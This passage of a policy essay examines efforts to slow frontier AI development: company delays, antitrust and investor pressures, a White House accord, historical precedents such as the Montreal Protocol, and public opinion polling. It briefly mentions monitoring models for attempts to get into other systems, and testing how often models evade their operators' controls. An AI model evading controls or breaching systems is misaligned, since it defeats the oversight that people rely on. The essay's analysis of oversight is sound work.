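Evaluators inside each company were supposed to remove such doubts. Zvi Mowshowitz calls the promises by Anthropic and OpenAI excellent but says that neither has given evaluators access to everything an employee can see, because both have trade secrets to protect. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, learning that a rival is close can make companies more reckless, so evaluators would ideally confirm that a company was keeping its commitments without revealing how far it had got. OpenAI's perplexity figures instead reveal its progress without showing what precautions it is taking.

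Investors are another obstacle. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, explains that a developer earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026). Suppose this period lasts 17 weeks. If a developer releases its model six weeks late and its rivals don't wait, it has 11 weeks left and loses about a third of its best earning time. If all developers release six weeks late, each still has 17 weeks. Most of the cost of a delay therefore comes from delaying alone.

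When Anthropic prepared to list its shares on the Nasdaq, it had to warn investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. But investors didn't seem alarmed by the November delay. The shares rose 5% on the day of the essay, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

The companies can't simply sign a contract to delay together, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Such agreements usually leave customers paying more or getting less. A joint promise to train models more slowly could look like one even if its purpose was safety. In the United States, customers as well as the government can bring antitrust cases, and a consumer suit in September 2026 made that risk more concrete. As Altman said, a company doesn't need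 an exemption to write safety cases or hire auditors, but Amodei thinks common limits on speed need government support. Each company is legally free to slow down alone, but that is the option it has most reason to avoid.

No outside body can make a company keep its commitments. Anthropic decides when its security is good enough to begin training, what counts as safety work during the 14 days, and whether to extend the wait. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

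### The White House accord

The US government has so far offered a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding".

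The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into other systems, set up an internal team to check that this monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it again, and make an independent committee of the board responsible for fixing what the others find. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies have no common auditor or standard way of testing. Two companies could both pass their audits while taking very different precautions.

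Trump's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they would introduce the controls. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

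These deadlines are the first to bind rival companies, including Google and Meta, to the same timetable. They may build some trust, since each company will be able to see whether the others have hired an auditor. But the deadlines concern how companies supervise their models, so a company could meet every one and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed.

### Regulatory capture and marketing

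Some critics think the calls to slow down serve the companies that make them. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. "If you don't," he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", which means that an industry or its largest firms shape regulation to their own advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that frontier labs, with their large legal teams, would end up writing the rules meant for them and keeping others out. He added that Amodei, who had much to say about aligning AI, did not discuss how to align the officials who would control it.

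The risk is real, and Altman has conceded that some people may use genuine dangers to argue for concentrating control in a few companies. Rich companies can also pay for audits, tests and resident evaluators more easily. But some of Amodei's proposals would hurt the leaders more. The waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier, so a follower could use its weaker models in research without waiting and catch up. He also opposes shielding developers from stricter state laws or from lawsuits, and a company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for both. By Sacks's test, Anthropic and OpenAI have done something without being forced to, though much less than they say is necessary.

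The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* treats the November essay as marketing. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the essay appeared. The company had disclosed the delay as a business risk in its prospectus on 26 October, and then presented it to the public as leadership on safety. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins, and the products that bring in money came out as usual.

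The post's author accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This seems right, and it makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic gave anything up, because a company can benefit from publicity about a delay that it would have made anyway. Amodei points to an earlier case, in which he says the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months.

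*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the chilly reception the proposals have had outside Anthropic. If other companies suspect that a rival is lobbying for its own benefit, they have less reason to believe its promises of restraint, so the suspicion makes coordination harder even if it is unfair.

### Whether the steps are far too small

Other critics take Amodei's fears seriously and think his response falls absurdly short. After the first essay, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he should stop. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises the lower speed to 85 km/h. Even if six more generations of Claude remained before people lost control, and all progress stopped during each 14-day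 wait, Anthropic would gain only 84 days. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain about 12 to 18 months.

The table above suggests that 84 days is generous, because research continues during the wait. Six weeks is also short by Amodei's own standard. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year. The delay may well be long enough, though, for its narrower purpose of making the next model harder to steal.

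Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. He supports a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), as do Mowshowitz and the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin. Scott Alexander has argued against it. The strategy doesn't depend on rivals stopping too. If a leading developer gave up a fortune by shutting down its frontier work, that would be far more convincing evidence of danger than an essay. Williams and Freund made a similar point about Anthropic's old pledge to pause.

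Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He says that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, that people would lose its benefits, and that he believes careful companies can build it safely. Only the first of these reasons would disappear if everyone stopped, so Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Without an answer, nobody can tell whether Anthropic would stop if its competitors did.

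Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar's response to Amodei's essay: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

### Which game the companies are playing

Anthropic's and OpenAI's conduct on slowing down, as opposed to stopping, fits an assurance game in which neither is confident enough that the other will hold back better than it fits a prisoner's dilemma. Proof that one company is holding back can persuade its rival to do the same only in an assurance game. Both companies have let in outside evaluators, and OpenAI has published figures it would rather have kept from competitors. They may also have done this to please the public or to head off a harsher law. Berkowitz suspects that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid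 a crackdown whose terms others set.

Assurance is harder to get when there are more companies. With the payoffs used earlier, a developer holds back if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will. The United States has about five frontier developers, so each has four rivals, and a single rival that races may be enough to make the others abandon their restraint. If a developer is 80% sure that each rival will hold back, and the rivals decide independently, it can be only 41% sure that all four will (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). It would need to be 84% sure of each to reach 50%. Altman's remark that some labs might not agree suggests that he is less confident than that.

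One or two of the others may be in a prisoner's dilemma. Google's run of releases would fit that, but it would also fit a company that wants restraint and doesn't believe its rivals are practicing it. Evaluators could tell which explanation is right if they had full access to every developer and could confirm that all of them were observing the same wait. A company that broke the wait even then would show that it preferred to race, and only a penalty would stop it. A law with penalties would work in both games, so the companies' requests for regulation don't show which one they think they are in.

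## How public alarm affected nuclear weapons and the ozone layer

Neither the AI companies nor the American and Chinese governments have agreed to limit the pace of AI, and people who expect public alarm to produce a limit often argue from history. Harris cites two precedents, the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, which both followed years of public concern. Alarm probably helped in both cases, but governments were giving up things they could replace fairly easily. Alarm did much less to slow the nuclear arms race.

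### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

By 1963 the nuclear powers had exploded more than 400 bombs above ground. Many people began to worry about fallout in 1954, when an American test in the Pacific covered a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive ash and one of the crew later died. Much of the concern was about strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions that behaves like calcium in the body. It settled on grass, cows passed it into their milk, and children who drank the milk stored it in their bones and teeth.

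In the 1950s the US government began studying strontium-90 in the bones of the dead, especially the young, and kept the project secret until 1956. In December 1958 a group of doctors and scientists in St. Louis started collecting baby teeth, which let them measure the substance in living children. Their best-known finding is that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much of it in their teeth as children born in 1950. The survey is said to have helped persuade President Kennedy to sign the test ban. He can't have known this figure, because children born in 1963 didn't start losing their teeth until about 1969, but he could have known the first results, from 1961, which showed levels rising in children born during the 1950s. Also in 1961, about 50,000 women marched against nuclear weapons in 60 American cities.

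The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Public alarm about fallout only partly explains the treaty. The superpowers had nearly gone to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba the previous October, and both leaders wanted to reduce the tension. Kennedy also hoped a ban would make it harder for more countries to build the bomb. Alarm had not stopped the Soviet Union from ending a pause in testing of nearly three years in 1961, or the United States from following soon after.

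The treaty also banned less testing than the protesters wanted. Negotiators had first tried to ban all tests, but they couldn't agree on how to detect underground ones or how many inspections to allow. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory, so a ban on those required very little trust and no inspections.

Governments also lost little by moving their tests underground. Suppose a government values testing in the atmosphere at 10 and testing underground at 9, and public anger about fallout lowers the value of atmospheric testing by 3. The government then gets 9 from testing underground and 7 from testing in the atmosphere, whatever its rival does. It would get nothing from giving up tests altogether, so the same anger would not produce a full ban.

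Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. France and China didn't sign, and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The world's stockpile of warheads roughly doubled, to about 70,000 in 1986. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, an externality that affected people everywhere, but the competition that had produced it continued. The treaty may have made the arms race easier to ignore, since the protest movement shrank once parents no longer had to worry about fallout in milk.

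### The nuclear freeze movement

The next wave of alarm was about nuclear war itself. Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, raised military spending, and appointed officials who said that Americans could survive a nuclear war. Campaigners had already proposed a freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. They renewed their efforts soon after he took office. In June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people, by some counts a million, marched in New York. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Nuking the Freeze* (1982), a quarter of American voters took part in referendums on the freeze that November. It won in eight of the nine states that voted on it.

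Many people who would never have marched for a nuclear freeze still supported one. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze, with little difference between rich and poor or men and women. Most did not want the United States to freeze alone. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, cites polls from 1982 in which as many as eight in ten supported a freeze, and about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honor one. People in an assurance game would answer this way if they had very little trust in the other side.

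Few supporters did anything about it. According to Fiske, most people didn't write to politicians, join or fund a campaign, or even sign a petition, although people in one survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and most Americans expected to die in one. They seldom thought about nuclear war, and there was no evidence that they expected their own actions to make a difference. Many also distrusted the campaigners. In a TIME poll taken soon after the referendums, 54% said that the movement mostly involved people who had often protested before, and only 32% saw it as a genuine grass-roots drive.

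The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one that autumn. Reagan never accepted a freeze, and in 1984 he won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported one. The result shows that a president could reject a policy supported by three-quarters of the public and still be re-elected. It doesn't show that voters had turned against the freeze, because they were also considering other issues, above all the economy.

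### "The Day After"

On 20 November 1983 the television network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and the slow deaths of the survivors. Overpeck puts the audience at about 100 million. About 46% of American homes with a television watched it, as did 62% of homes with a set on at the time. David Craig, who wrote a book about the film, says in GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) that a drama could reach more people than news programs about the arms race did. If showing people a catastrophe can change policy, as supporters of the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc* hope, this film should have changed it.

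Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone before and after *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. The film did not transform people's views on nuclear war or defense, and it started no new movement. The one surprising change was a rise in support for Reagan. Overpeck reports that a George Washington University poll also found no change in support for the freeze, but this may well be the same research, since one of Crossen's co-authors taught there.

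Polls of the general public show little change in how much people worried after the film. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, compared answers to a question pollsters repeated during 1983. The share of Americans who worried "a lot" about nuclear war was 51% in June, 59% in late September and 60% in early December. Nearly all the increase came before the film, and the September poll was taken after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. Powell suggests that people were already about as worried as they were going to be.

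Other measures did change. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned the same households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. The salience of nuclear war, meaning the weight people give it when they vote or act, had increased. People were also more likely to say they intended to do something to prevent it, especially if they had watched the film. But they felt less able to make a difference, and fewer of them wanted to survive a nuclear war. Many of these changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched, which suggests weeks of argument about the film had as much effect as the film itself. Something else in the news could also have been responsible, as the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe.

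Polls on national priorities fit this mixed result. In December 1983, 18% of Americans named nuclear war or a related subject as the country's most important problem, compared with an average of 9% over the year. But 52% named jobs or the economy.

So the film seems to have raised attention and fear without changing what people wanted the government to do. This is not very surprising, since most Americans already wanted a mutual freeze and thought nuclear war would be horrible. The film also offered no remedy. After the broadcast, an ABC presenter asked Secretary of State George Shultz what citizens could do, and he suggested that they support the president's policies. Someone in the studio audience pointed out that everything in the film could still happen after a freeze, since both countries would keep their existing weapons.

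This lack of a remedy may matter for campaigns about other dangers. Powell cites a study of high school seniors in which those who often worried about nuclear war were more interested in politics, while those who thought humanity would probably be wiped out were less interested. These beliefs may not have caused the difference, but a campaign that convinces people of a danger and leaves them feeling helpless could lose supporters it needs.

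### Reagan and the treaty of 1987

The film might still have mattered if it changed Reagan's mind. He watched it at Camp David six weeks before the public did. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he called it "very effective" and said it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. His tone did change. In January 1984, less than a year after calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire", he gave a speech about what ordinary Americans and Russians had in common.

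But in the diary Reagan also concluded from the film that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war, both of which he already believed. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, he dismissed the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda that his administration would "take over" to defend its existing policy.

The same entry suggests other reasons for the change in tone. That day Reagan attended a "most sobering" briefing on the American plan for nuclear war. He also wrote that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that the United States ought to tell them it did not intend to attack, and he discussed with Shultz how to open new channels to Moscow. Earlier that month the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for the start of a nuclear attack. The film may have added to these worries, but nobody can separate its effect from the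 effects of these other events.

It is even harder to credit the film with the treaty that Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, which eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Reagan had proposed most of this in November 1981, two years before the broadcast, when he offered to cancel the new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The Soviet Union refused, and three days after the film it walked out of the talks to protest the American deployment.

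Most of the movement toward a treaty came later and from the Soviet side. Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons because the economy was stagnating. That concern had far more influence in Moscow than any American film or referendum. At first he insisted that any deal also limit Reagan's missile defense program. He dropped this condition in February 1987, and the two countries signed a treaty within ten months. It let each side inspect the other's missile sites and required the Soviet Union to give up more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

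There is a stronger case that public alarm influenced Reagan's offer of 1981. Huge crowds in Western Europe were protesting against the planned American missiles that autumn, and the offer was partly a response to them. Some of his advisers liked it because they expected the Soviet Union to reject it. On this account, protest led the United States to make an offer that a later Soviet leader could accept. Reagan's supporters reply that the Soviet Union bargained only because the United States had deployed the missiles despite the protests. These explanations could both be true, and neither requires that a film changed public opinion.

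### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

The response to ozone depletion is the most encouraging precedent. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were damaging the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

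This was still a hypothesis, and nobody had measured any ozone loss attributable to CFCs. Many American consumers stopped buying spray cans anyway, which accounted for roughly half of the CFCs used in the country. In 1975 the manufacturer Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using the gases in its American products, and in 1978 the United States banned them in most spray cans. The change was easy because consumers could buy pump sprays or roll-on deodorants, and manufacturers could use other propellants, which were cheaper.

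Few other countries followed the United States, and CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, foam and electronics than in aerosols. World production fell for some years and then rose again. But by 1986 the American ban had led American producers to support an international limit, which would bind their competitors too. They had lost their largest market at home while their European rivals kept theirs, and they feared that Congress or the courts would impose further limits on them alone.

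In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to protect the ozone layer but set no targets for CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, a much greater loss than models had predicted. The discovery of this ozone hole revived public attention and added urgency to the talks. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole.

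The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later revisions required a complete phase-out, and every country has now joined. Public alarm started the process, but several features of the industry made it much easier to finish.

About 20 companies made nearly all of the world's CFCs, and one, DuPont, made about a quarter. These companies could expect to sell the replacements. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce those too.

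The United States also had reason to act alone, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that even if no other country cut ozone-depleting chemicals, deep American cuts would be worth far more to Americans than they cost, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.

The protocol used trade restrictions to give countries that valued the ozone layer less a reason to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and later stopped buying some products that contained them. Suppose a country saves 6 by staying out and continuing to use CFCs, and would lose exports worth 10 if all its customers joined. If members account for a share s of those exports, the country loses 10 × s by staying out. It gains by staying out until s reaches 60%, after which joining is better. The restrictions therefore turned the decision into an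 assurance game, in which each country that joined gave the others more reason to join.

The protocol also dealt with the problem of who would go first by taking effect only after at least 11 countries that together used two-thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it. In the example, if those countries also bought two-thirds of the exports, a country that stayed out would lose 6.7 from the first day. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. China and India joined soon after governments agreed on the fund.

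Cheating on the CFC ban has been rare, but in 2018 researchers noticed from air measurements that somebody was making a banned CFC again. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the findings became public. Researchers can detect production at a hidden factory because the gas spreads around the world.

### Human germline editing

Germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants can inherit. Harris says that a race to create designer babies and super soldiers could have seemed inevitable, but that even the United States and China coordinated to prevent such work once the risk of unintended changes elsewhere in the genome became clear.

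The two countries coordinated less closely than this suggests. In 2015 their scientific academies and Britain's held a summit, whose organizers declared it irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until the technique was safe and had broad social support. The two governments acted separately. Congress barred the US drug regulator from considering trials, while China relied on guidelines. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China then made implanting edited embryos a crime.

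Restraint on creating gene-edited babies has mostly held, but it was started by scientists and lawmakers rather than a large public movement. It also required giving up little. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by having doctors test their embryos, and no army expects an advantage from editing future soldiers, because they would take 18 years to grow up. The restraint may weaken as the technique improves, and American start-ups have recently announced plans to develop it.

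### How AI compares

| | Atmospheric tests | Intermediate-range missiles | CFCs | Germline editing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of harm | High, in milk and teeth | Only in films and forecasts | Low at first, then high | A single known case | Some incidents, but not the worst harms |
| Number of producers | A few states | Two states | About 20 companies | Many capable laboratories | About ten leading companies |
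| Ease of verification | Easy from abroad | Hard without inspectors | Fairly easy through trade and air samples | Hard before a birth | Hard without inspectors |
| Substitutes | Underground tests | Other nuclear weapons | Other propellants and coolants | Embryo testing | Existing and specialized models |
| Incentive to defect | Weak | Moderate | Weak under trade penalties | Weak | Strong |

The harm from AI is more visible than it was a few years ago. The public has seen the attack on Hugging Face, as well as fraud, deepfakes and lost jobs. But the most serious claims, about loss of control, still rest on forecasts, as the fear of nuclear war did. AI has no equivalent of strontium-90, which let outsiders measure a child's exposure to fallout before the child fell ill. Independent evaluators could provide a similar measure by testing how often models evade their operators' controls and publishing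 the results every few months.

The small number of producers looks like as much of an advantage with AI as it was with CFCs. A handful of American companies and several Chinese ones build the most capable models, and they depend on even fewer makers of advanced chips. This advantage may not last, because other companies can follow the leaders quickly. Unlike a CFC factory, a released model can help others build the next one.

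An agreement on AI would be harder to verify than the test ban or the Montreal Protocol. A large data center is easy to find because it uses so much electricity, but nobody can tell from outside whether its chips are training a more dangerous model or serving customers. The missile treaty of 1987 is a better guide, because the two superpowers let in each other's inspectors despite forty years of distrust. But inspectors might learn an AI company's most valuable methods by examining its training runs, while they learn little about how to build better missiles by counting them.

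Developers that slow down can still sell substitutes, such as more reliable versions of existing models or specialized systems for medicine and science, which may give customers much of what they want. These are poor substitutes for a company or government that wants the most capable general system. Private use is the more worrying substitute. If alarm produced a law that restricted only public releases, companies could keep training stronger models and use them internally, much as governments moved nuclear tests underground. The public would see fewer incidents while the danger of losing control of AI kept growing.

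AI differs most from the successful precedents in the incentive to defect. A country that kept making CFCs gained only slightly cheaper refrigerators, while some American leaders believe that the country that wins in AI will dominate the others. The incentive would shrink if they stopped believing this, or came to fear losing control of AI more than losing the race. Governments could also try to copy the ozone treaty's trade penalties by selling advanced chips only to countries that accept common limits. That threat would work best on countries that can still buy the chips freely. The United States already restricts sales to China, so it would have to offer China more chips in return for joining. This would give up part of the lead that makes some Americans willing to slow down.

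## What the public thinks about AI and whether information changes it

As with the nuclear freeze in the 1980s, most Americans say they want restraint in AI development, but there is much less evidence that they care enough to act on it. Warnings about AI can change what people think, but the measured changes are mostly small, and the main experiments didn't check whether they last.

### What Americans think

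In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked American adults about the pace of AI development. Of those surveyed, 64% called it too fast and 8% too slow (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), while 27% thought it was about right (Associated Press, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

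Other polls from 2026 also found more worry than enthusiasm. The table gives shortened versions of their questions. The Reuters/Ipsos figures come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, the Quinnipiac figures from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Pew figures from Roser (2026), *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*.

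| Poll | Question | Cautious answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast, 64% | Too slowly, 8% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good, 55% | Bad, 13% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, same poll | Should the US put safe development first, or staying ahead of the world? | Safe development, 73% | Staying ahead, 23% |
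| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Yes, 86% | No, 9% |
| Pew, 22–28 June, 3,488 adults | Does the growing use of AI make you more concerned or more excited? | More concerned, 52% | More excited, 9% |

Roser compared five surveys that selected people at random. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the share of positive views depended on the question. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, and 9% said they were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 34% said more good.

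Wording also affects how many people seem to want a slowdown. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. That total of 77% is far higher than the 55% who told Reuters/Ipsos that a slowdown would be good, though nearly a third of people in that poll were unsure or didn't answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Some of the support for a slowdown may come from general unease about change, since 80% of Americans told Ipsos in 2025 that the world was changing too fast.

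People who use AI often are more likely to support a pause than people who use it infrequently. In August, Just Capital (2026), a non-profit that rates companies on how they treat workers and the public, found that 78% of people who used AI a few times a week supported a pause, and daily users were about as supportive. Support was lower among infrequent users because more of them were unsure.

Democrats and Republicans agree more about the direction of AI policy than about its urgency. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks "very serious".

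The preference for safety over staying ahead suggests that the argument about China has not persuaded most of the public. But fewer people might have chosen safety if the Reuters/Ipsos question had said that China would probably overtake the United States as a result.

People can also be alarmed about AI without agreeing with Harris about the race. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% said people using AI to do harm and 33% said autonomous AI agents. Someone who mainly fears hostile governments with powerful AI may want their own country to stay ahead.

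Campaigners have also commissioned polls, which need more caution because campaigners choose the questions and can decide which results to publish. A YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which advocates stricter rules, found in July 2023 that 70% of American voters thought reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 adults in which 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. Both results are close to what independent pollsters found later, so there is little sign that the campaigners distorted them.

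### Opinion in other countries

In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more likely to feel nervous about it, according to the Social Science Research Council. In Ipsos's 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought products and services that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans.

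That is a large gap, but it probably overstates how relaxed the Chinese public is. Ipsos's respondents in China are more urban and better educated than the population, and some may hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes. The question was also about everyday products. A person can enjoy those and still not want anyone to race towards superintelligence, so we can't tell from the survey whether Harris is right that people in China would share his audience's unease.

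Fear of losing control of AI is common in at least one other rival of the United States. Komsomolskaya Pravda reports a November 2026 online poll of 1,800 Russians, in which 59% considered the fear justified and 31% thought it exaggerated. Older Russians were the most worried, whereas AP-NORC found more concern among Americans under 30 than among those over 60.

Neither of the two leading AI powers is widely trusted to regulate the technology. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore need more than their promises to reassure people in other countries.

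### What people know and how much it matters to them

Polls measure how people feel about AI better than they measure what people know. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll from September, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But people often overstate how closely they follow the news, and someone who saw a headline may not know what the companies proposed or which of them had slowed down.

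Beliefs about what AI can do have changed slowly. In 2026, Americans still thought AI was worse than people at every task Gallup had also asked about in 2023. The share who thought AI gave worse medical advice fell by only five percentage points in those three years, while the models improved greatly. If people judge AI's danger by what they think it can do now, many may be underestimating that danger.

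People can worry about AI and still vote on the cost of living. The best international evidence on how AI ranks among people's concerns is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among other problems. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI. The survey came before the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' calls to slow down, so AI may rank higher now.

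AI seems to be much more prominent among people's concerns in a later survey. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports on Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which questioned 1,221 adults in April 2026. About 52% were afraid that AI would harm politics, making this the third most common fear, after corrupt officials (61%) and a new world war (58%). Fear that AI would harm the economy came seventh.

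This was the first year the researchers asked specifically about AI, so the ranking doesn't show that fear of AI has grown. The ranking also measures how many people fear each thing, not how much each fear matters to them. About as many respondents feared that a loved one would become seriously ill as feared AI, and most of them don't base their vote on that fear.

AI may affect people most directly through their jobs. According to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 53% of Americans worried in June that they or someone they lived with could lose a job to AI. But voters who want the government to act have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

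### Experiments with warnings

Polls can't show whether a warning changed anyone's mind, because people who read about AI may have been more worried to begin with. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning what people read. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups saw five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none.

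The headlines about existential threats raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by 0.28 if 28 of every 100 people moved up one point and the rest didn't change. On a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

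That correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, the usual 5% threshold would have produced about three false positives.

The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The results were mixed but mostly suggested that it does not. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

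Reading about extinction probably doesn't make people forget present harms, although a small effect is possible. The topic could distract institutions even if it doesn't distract individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a government office with ten staff can't have all of them work on both problems full time, whatever its voters think.

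Longer texts can have clearer effects. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", changes people's views. It made little or no difference. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks.

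Those readers came away with a less positive view of AI's effect on society, and the evidence for this change was very strong. They were also less confident that tests could make AI safe. But the evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, the central fear of many campaigners.

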